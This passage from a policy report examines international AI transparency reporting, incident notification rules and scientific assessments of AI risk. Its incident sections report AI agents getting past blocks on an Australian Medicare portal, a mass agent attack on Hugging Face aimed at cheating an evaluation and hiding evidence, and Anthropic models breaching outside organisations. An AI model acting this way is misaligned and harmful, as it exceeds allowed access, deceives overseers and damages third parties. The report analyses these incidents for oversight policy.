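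Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies often answered that they did without explaining how. Most did not distinguish current practices from plans. They described red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but seldom gave error rates or other results. Some of the companies with the most to report gave the least detail, linking to their own policies and system cards instead. Companies can change those pages after filing, so the OECD's archive does not reliably preserve their original claims.

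Preparing the reports had some benefit inside the companies, though foreign governments get little of it. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive teams talking.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version. It has separate tracks for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI, and several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. More than 50 organisations promised to file, according to the OECD (2026). The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, but not Anthropic. It also included the online retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

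According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 organisations had filed reports by the end of September, so at least twenty of those that had promised to file had not yet done so. The OECD originally wanted reports by 1 September for its next analysis but will now include any that arrive by 15 January 2027.

The tick-boxes have made it possible to count the answers. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of these have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and networks an agent can reach. That last count is useful because the agents in the summer's break-ins did their damage through networks they should not have been able to reach. But a tick shows only that a company claims to have a practice. As more schools and retailers file,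 averages across all the reports will also reveal less about the few companies that build frontier models.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

European law requires the same companies to hand over more detailed documents, but far fewer people can read them. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety chapter with input from industry and civil society.

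A signatory must give the AI Office two main documents. Its safety framework has to define levels of risk in measurable terms, state what safeguards apply at each level, and estimate when the company expects to build a model that reaches the next level. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which required thresholds but no forecast. The second document is a Model Report for each new model, in which the company:

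- describes the model and how it is meant to behave;
- explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would change its mind;
- sets out its tests and results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- attaches any available reports by independent evaluators, or explains why it used none.

The samples are a good idea because an official who reads a model's answers can judge whether the company scored them sensibly. Every signatory must also cover the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office should therefore be able to find a section on each one in every report. But each company defines its own risk levels, so even the AI Office may struggle to rank the companies.

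The company must submit the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market, or within 15 working days if it supplies an interim version first. It may not redact the report unless national security law requires it to.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

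On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, and it issued requests for information that month. A developer can refuse a request from a foreign safety institute, but a company that ignores a formal request from the Commission, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential material to themselves, which limits what other governments can learn. However, the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed on adequate protection. Such an agreement would probably help a country without frontier developers more than another declaration would.

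The public gets less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

Californian law requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement by outside evaluators. Foreign governments can read the report on the day of release, though the developer can remove sensitive details. Developers also send California's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because, as Delaney points out in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. He proposes a single reporting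 standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU.

Information a company prepared for one regulator can also become public through the Hiroshima reports. The French group CeSIA compared the new questionnaire with the EU's rules and found that 80% of its questions cover topics the EU rules also address. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* adds that 58% of those overlapping questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. A company that has already prepared this information for the EU could publish much of it with little extra work, if it wants to.

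### Comparing two companies on cyberattacks

Suppose an official in Oslo wants to know whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would give more help to someone planning a cyberattack. She needs to know what level of ability each company considers dangerous, which tests it ran, and how its models performed.

The official will have trouble comparing the companies' thresholds. OpenAI has formal thresholds for cyberattacks, and Astra reached the higher one. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but none for cyberattacks, so a Claude model could become very capable at hacking without crossing a threshold that she could compare with OpenAI's. British tests of Claude Mythos Preview later showed that the lack of a threshold did not mean Claude was harmless.

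The test results are hard to compare too. Each company chooses its own hacking challenges and test settings. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic assessment, counts a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and many companies publish too little to qualify. No company in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. This matters for hacking challenges because solutions to many of them are online, and a model may repeat a solution from its training data instead of solving the challenge.

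The official would do better to ignore both companies' figures and use UK AISI's. The institute's comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 lets her conclude that they were about equally capable, which she could not have established from the system cards. But the comparison does not cover Astra, and she depends on the institute to test the models she cares about and publish the results.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

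*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

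| Company | Score in 2025 (out of 100) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| xAI | 14 | New |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |

The average fell from 58 to 41, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a reversal of earlier progress. But part of the fall came from the four newcomers, which all scored below the average. The nine companies graded in both years lost only about six points on average. The questions also became harder, with only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and 55 completely new. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

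The total score is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. Companies earn points for naming their web crawlers, explaining how they pay data workers and reporting water use. These are reasonable things to ask about, but OpenAI could double its score without disclosing anything more about cyberattacks. IBM's score of 95 reflects its openness, and IBM does not build the most capable models.

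Outsiders can still examine some models whose developers score low on transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly despite releasing their models' weights. A foreign institute can download such a model and test it without asking permission, which for many purposes is more useful than a thorough system card. But the institute still won't learn what the company knew about the risks before release.

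### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help an attacker. If a developer published the prompts that get past its safeguards, a working exploit that its model wrote, or a detailed account of how it guards its model weights, criminals could use them that day. This justifies redacting those details, but not withholding whole results. An attacker gains very little from knowing that a model solved 70% of a set of challenges in ten attempts, or what score would have made the company stop.

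Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information about severe risks. A competitor could learn something from a model's architecture or training data, and training data can also lead to lawsuits, such as the copyright suit Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. Safety test results reveal much less about how to build a model. Developers can also give regulators what they won't publish, as the EU's code requires. According to the OECD, business customers already receive some information under contract that companies don't share with the public.

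Some companies object to the work of disclosure or to being compared with others. Ten declined to take part in the transparency index. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Companies that filed Hiroshima reports strongly opposed any ranking because it could penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part.

The evidence on whether scoring companies makes them more transparent is mixed. In 2024, when researchers were about to score them, companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Scoring may prompt companies to disclose more at first and then discourage those that expect to do badly from taking part, although the harder questions may also have put them off. A legal duty to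 report would stop companies from avoiding a bad score by declining to take part.

### The format and repository promised in Paris

The Paris signatories promised a standard format and a shared public repository for their evaluation findings. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, this "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The signatories also see a role for the Network in making results comparable and available to countries in different regions. Neither the format nor the repository appears to exist as of early December 2026, a month after the signing.

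The closest thing to a Paris repository is the OECD's public collection of Hiroshima reports, which readers can search by keyword, country and period. Four of the nine companies on the Dutch list, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, have also promised to file under the new version of Hiroshima reporting. The OECD could host a Paris repository sooner than a new body could, but its current questionnaire covers organisations and their procedures, while a repository of findings would need to cover particular models.

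For the official in Oslo, a usable entry on cyberattacks could fit on one page. It would give the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the name of the test, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the success rate with its margin of error, and who ran the test. It would also include the developer's threshold and how close the model came to it. None of this would help an attacker, and testers already have most of it. Getting companies to use the same tests will be harder, since a company that expects to look worse than its rivals can choose its own test instead. The signatories could begin by asking UK AISI and other members of the Network to enter their published findings in a common format.

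The repository will have large gaps even if it works, because several of the largest developers did not sign the declaration. Public institutes could fill some of the gaps by testing open-weight models themselves, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. For the closed models of companies that do not sign, other countries will have to rely on what American and European law requires those companies to publish.

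## How do governments hear of a serious AI incident in another country?

A government usually hears of an AI incident that began abroad because the developer decides to tell it, a victim notices, or a journalist finds out. No treaty specifically requires states to warn each other about such incidents. Under the few laws on reporting them, companies report to officials in places such as Brussels or Sacramento, who do not have to tell the country where the damage occurred.

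### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased agent research Australian spending on medicines in an internal evaluation. The agent got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. These included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

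| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files (still 18 June in California) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
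| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes most of these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The usual figure of 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the gap is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

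For up to 54 of those days, nobody seems to have known about the breach. OpenAI found it only after the July attack on Hugging Face, when it searched the records of its evaluation and training runs. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

OpenAI then knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. It said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company had contacts in the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach then.

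The government took another nine days to inform its own leaders. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the inbox attracted hoaxes. The agency rated the impact as low. The Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for 22 September, a week after the portal went offline. Nobody had told the AI Safety Institute until a ministerial aide asked about it by text on 19 September, because "we will get asked when they were advised".

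At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

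Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Many governments may therefore depend on a company searching its own records to learn what its agents have done in their countries.

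### Hugging Face and Anthropic

In the Hugging Face case, the first report came from the victim. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR and Redwood Research published separate accounts on 26 August, and METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

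Hugging Face told the public within days, but it knew only that someone had broken in, so OpenAI had to reveal that the intruder was a rogue AI system. No AI law clearly required either company to alert foreign governments, though data-protection rules may have applied to Hugging Face.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic seems to have found these cases itself, and the public heard of them up to four months later. Again, no duty to warn other governments appears to have applied. The company later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions into Australian government sites and told the October hearing that it had found none.

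Late disclosure is common. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of its incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems.

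### What counts as an incident, and how soon a company must report it

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI *incident* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A *serious* incident involves death or comparably grave damage. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a *hazard*. The Medicare breach was at least a hazard, and whether it was an incident depends on whether reading aggregate statistics without permission counts as harm. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering details such as the system involved and the harm done. Countries that used the same criteria could compare their records, but the framework doesn't require anyone to report anything and sets no deadline.

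The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks;
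- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A company can send an incomplete first report. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Act has similar deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but an experimental research agent would not normally count as one.

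California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows much of California's wording, sets a general deadline of 72 hours, effective January 2027.

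Suppose that OpenAI first learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August and that each rule applied from that day.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due by | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Arguable |
| EU code, other serious harm | 15 days | 27 August | No, since nobody has found such harm |
| California | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not, since nobody was hurt and catastrophe was not in prospect |
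| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | Not in force, and unlikely to cover it later |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have arrived two weeks after the latest of these dates. The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because most of the rules would not have required a report at all.

The EU code comes closest to covering the breach, since OpenAI has signed it and it specifically mentions cyberattacks. But it may not apply, because Services Australia rated the impact as low, the breach took place outside the EU, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly more serious. If the code covered that attack despite the research exemption, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it to the AI Office.

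Neither the EU nor California would have had to tell Australia. The Californian law lets officials pass reports to the state's legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The Commission would have needed a confidentiality agreement with Australia before sharing a report.

Australia now wants its own reporting rule. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, and it plans to legislate in 2027. Officials have so far only been asked to consider deadlines for reporting, and the published review contains no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Other news reports make the duty sound more settled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will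 have to report "immediately", and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says "rapidly".

OpenAI's disclosure policy of 16 September would not have helped much. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the policy has three tracks: OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but sets no fixed timetable for complex ones. Cases that affect outsiders go on the complex track, where OpenAI intends only to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Hugging Face attack would have gone there too, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI therefore sets no deadline for publishing the incidents that matter most to other governments. There are reasons to delay publication,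 such as giving the victim time to repair its systems, but they do not justify a delay in telling the victim.

### How states warn each other of nuclear accidents and epidemics

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Western governments learned of it two days later, after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Five months after the disaster, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. For epidemics, the 2005 International Health Regulations require states to warn the World Health Organization (WHO).

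| | Convention of 1986 | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety | An event that meets at least two of four criteria: serious impact, unusual or unexpected, risk of international spread, risk of travel or trade restrictions |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
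| Recipient | States that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency itself | The WHO, which informs other states |
| Contact point | Available at all times | A national office, reachable at all times |
| If the state is silent | No set procedure | The WHO can use other sources and demand a first reply within 24 hours |

Despite the convention, states do not always report radioactive releases. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to a source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were responsible, and no state has acknowledged the release. Because the levels were low, the responsible state could have argued that they did not reach the convention's threshold for notification.

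The health regulations have a more precise trigger and a deadline, but states miss that deadline too. On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up reports of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan from a public notice and an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. But because the WHO had the power to act on other sources, it did not have to wait for China to come forward.

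South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, as the regulations require. Within days, other governments banned travel from southern Africa. The next government to find a variant will remember those bans, and a state that reports a rogue AI system could likewise expect bans on its companies' products.

An AI alert system will be harder to run than those for radiation and disease in one respect. Other countries can detect signs of radiation or disease for themselves, while an agent's intrusion may look like any other hack or go unnoticed. Knowledge of an incident also starts with a company, which must report it to its government before that government can warn others. OpenAI has said it is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

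### What an alert system has to settle

A useful definition of a serious incident has to include near misses. Rules that depend on death or grave damage leave out the Medicare breach, although an agent that can enter a statistics portal without permission might later enter something more important. OpenAI decided not to disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki site because, it said, this was not a security incident. Governments could extend the definition to any case where an AI system enters or alters an outside system without permission, or escapes its developer's controls. That would cover the breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the July incident in which the British institute's own test agents acted against real organisations.

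A definition this broad needs a threshold, or governments will receive more warnings than they can read. OpenAI's notices alone went to more than 100 organisations. The affected organisation and its national cyber agency should hear of every case. Other governments need an alert only if the system is still active, the same thing could happen in their countries, or the target was critical infrastructure or a government. As with the health regulations, officials could decide this by answering a few short questions before anyone knows the full damage.

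The deadline should start when a company reasonably suspects an incident, because a company that waits for certainty can keep delaying its report by investigating further. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if his figure applies only to the fastest attacks, 15 days is too long for a warning meant to prevent damage elsewhere. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, but the EU's system of a short first report followed by updates handles this reasonably well.

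Every country also needs a contact point that is staffed at night and has the authority to wake a minister. In Australia the obvious choice is the Signals Directorate, which contacted OpenAI the day after it learned of the breach. Countries without such an agency could use their national computer emergency team. The contact must tell any national AI safety institute the same day. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has the same details to settle. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or who will staff each end.

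Confidentiality is necessary at first, since a public warning about an unfixed weakness also reaches attackers. But governments can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Some of this caution was justified while his staff were still checking their logs. It would be safer to set a deadline in advance for both sides to publish, and extend it only while a weakness remains unfixed.

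Those who report incidents also need protection. A company that admits a break-in may be confessing to a crime. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm, which would encourage developers to be careful but could also discourage them from reporting. HeadTopics reports that companies which report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. That protection should not extend to the harm itself, or a careless developer could escape punishment simply by reporting it. Employees need a way to report what their employer conceals, and states need some assurance against reprisals like those South Africa suffered.

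Rules only work if someone is looking for incidents. An Australian parliamentary committee therefore recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In the Medicare case, these experts could have shortened the 29 days of silence after OpenAI found the breach. They could have shortened the 54 days before the discovery only if they had been able to watch the training and evaluation runs themselves.

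### The alert commitment in Paris

The Paris Declaration covers the right subject matter for an alert system but leaves most of the details for later. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories recognise the value of sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on "material precursor signals of serious harm". The second phrase is broad enough to cover near misses such as the Medicare breach, which Californian law probably leaves out. But the signatories have not yet agreed how to classify incidents, and they give no threshold for "serious".

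Their only deadline is that information should be "timely". OpenAI, which signed the declaration, could have waited 29 days in August and September and still claimed to have met that standard.

The signatories name no contact points either, though they want rapid alerts to build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents. Using those arrangements is sensible because many countries already have cyber agencies that take urgent calls, and a separate AI hotline would take years to become as familiar. The signatories do not explain how to keep warnings confidential or when to make them public.

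The promised whistleblower channels are the strongest part, but they protect only individuals, not companies or states that report their own mistakes.

Neither Australia nor the United States, where the agent's developer is based, signed the declaration. An Australian official who read it after another breach would still not know whom to call in Washington. The nine governments that signed could exchange their contacts' names and after-hours phone numbers now, and include Australia, before they agree on what counts as an incident.

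## Have the conferences produced a shared scientific view of the risks?

Scientists who advise governments now largely agree on what frontier models can do and on how far safeguards lag behind. They disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, especially a lasting loss of control over AI systems. The United States supports neither of the two main international assessments, which leaves a large gap in agreement among governments.

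### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at Bletchley asked for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of published research on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the report and its secretariat is in UK AISI.

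Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how a team of more than thirty people wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept and had "full discretion" over the content, so neither the advisers nor the governments that nominated them could remove a sentence.

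Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Britain, France, Japan and Kenya, nominated an adviser to the edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN, though press reports often describe it as backed by 30 countries. Australia chose Liming Zhu of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Nominating an adviser is a weak form of backing, since the edition states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

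The United States is not on the list, although it supported the first edition in January 2025. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts but declined to put their name to the final version. Their reasons are unclear. Their absence weakened the report's authority more than its content, because researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write it, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though no Chinese developer.

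The contributors also hold very different views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who considers human extinction a real possibility, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology. A finding that both can accept deserves more weight than one from either camp alone.

### What the 2026 edition found about severe risks

The evidence was strongest on cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the software flaws that the organisers had planted. One developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. But nobody had reported a real-world attack carried out entirely by an AI system, and the evidence did not show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

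The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which a model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. It remains uncertain how much such help matters to someone who lacks the materials.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities, but models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

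Loss of control is also the subject of the widest recorded disagreement. Some experts find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, there is much more evidence for several risks, and risk management is improving but insufficient.

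Bengio and his co-authors also found it difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mandatory measures are justified. This difficulty partly explains why governments never produced the risk thresholds they had promised in Seoul. It does not fully excuse them, because governments regularly set cautious limits on other hazards before the science is settled.

The edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its statement that no AI system had been reported to carry out a whole attack alone was out of date within six months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July.

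### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The UN Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

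The panel's mandate is broader than the Safety Report's, covering the benefits of non-military AI as well as its risks. The panel publishes yearly reports and shorter thematic briefs. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members took office, so that all 193 UN member states could have it before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

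Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Even so, its members agreed on some stark findings. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports two of them, that science cannot guarantee AI agents will follow instructions and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, reports another, that without standard independent tests the public depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety.

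On 21 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the panel published a thematic brief about it. The members concluded that a real system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the three factors in the Safety Report. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explains that the agents pursued a goal nobody had assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence. Making such an agent more competent does not solve the problem, because it then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

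The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it used the term differently from the Safety Report. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." an autonomous system. The July attack arguably met that definition, at least for a few days, but not the Safety Report's, because OpenAI was able to contain the agents. A minister who read both could conclude either that loss of control has already happened or that it is still hypothetical, even though Bengio helped lead both bodies.

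*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes the panel for presenting a company's negligence as a technical mystery and sidelining corporate liability. The first criticism seems overstated. The panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson and listed failures in network isolation, credentials, monitoring and response, although it did treat misaligned goals as the more serious concern. The second criticism is stronger, though the panel's mandate does not let it prescribe policy.

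McNeil (2026) makes a more general criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is always partly political. The panel's choice of its first case is a good example, because a brief on AI and mental health, another subject of the *Preliminary Report*, would have given world leaders a different idea of what is urgent.

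### Comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for such bodies, but it gives governments much more power over the text.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing experts | Nominate advisers, but not the writers | Appoint members in the General Assembly | Nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them |
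| Who has the last word | The writers | The members | Authors on the full report; governments on the summary |
| Speed | Yearly, with two shorter updates in 2025 | Yearly, with briefs in between | A full assessment every five to seven years |
| Access to developers' data | No right to it; companies comment on drafts | No right to it | Relies mostly on public research |

The UN panel and the Safety Report are formally about equally independent, because no government can veto the findings of either. The UN panel has the broader mandate from states, and UN officials are not allowed to review its conclusions. The Safety Report depends on one government for its secretariat, but its writers have published long lists of contributors and reviewers. Tucker and colleagues, by contrast, complain of the UN panel's "structural opacity".

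Their shared weakness is limited access to data. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* repeats the brief's figures of about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which match those METR had published 26 days earlier. If OpenAI had not shared its records, the panel would have had little to assess. The Secretary-General has encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they can decline.

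IPCC authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, with the authors present to check that it still matches the evidence. This makes it awkward for a government to dispute the facts later, and negotiators can start from a text that everyone has accepted. Approval does not make governments act on the text. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, but two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

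Approval also removes content and takes time. In 2014, governments approving one IPCC summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the underlying report. The IPCC's August 2021 report on climate science covered papers accepted by the end of that January. A six-month gap matters little for the climate, but an AI report with the same gap, published on the day of the Hugging Face attack, would have missed Claude Mythos Preview.

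Requiring consensus would also have let the United States, which voted against the UN panel's appointment, block or dilute the panel's findings. For frontier AI, the writers' freedom therefore seems worth the loss of official approval. Governments could recover some of the benefit of approval by stating publicly, within a few months of each report, which findings they accept.

### The scientists' own meetings

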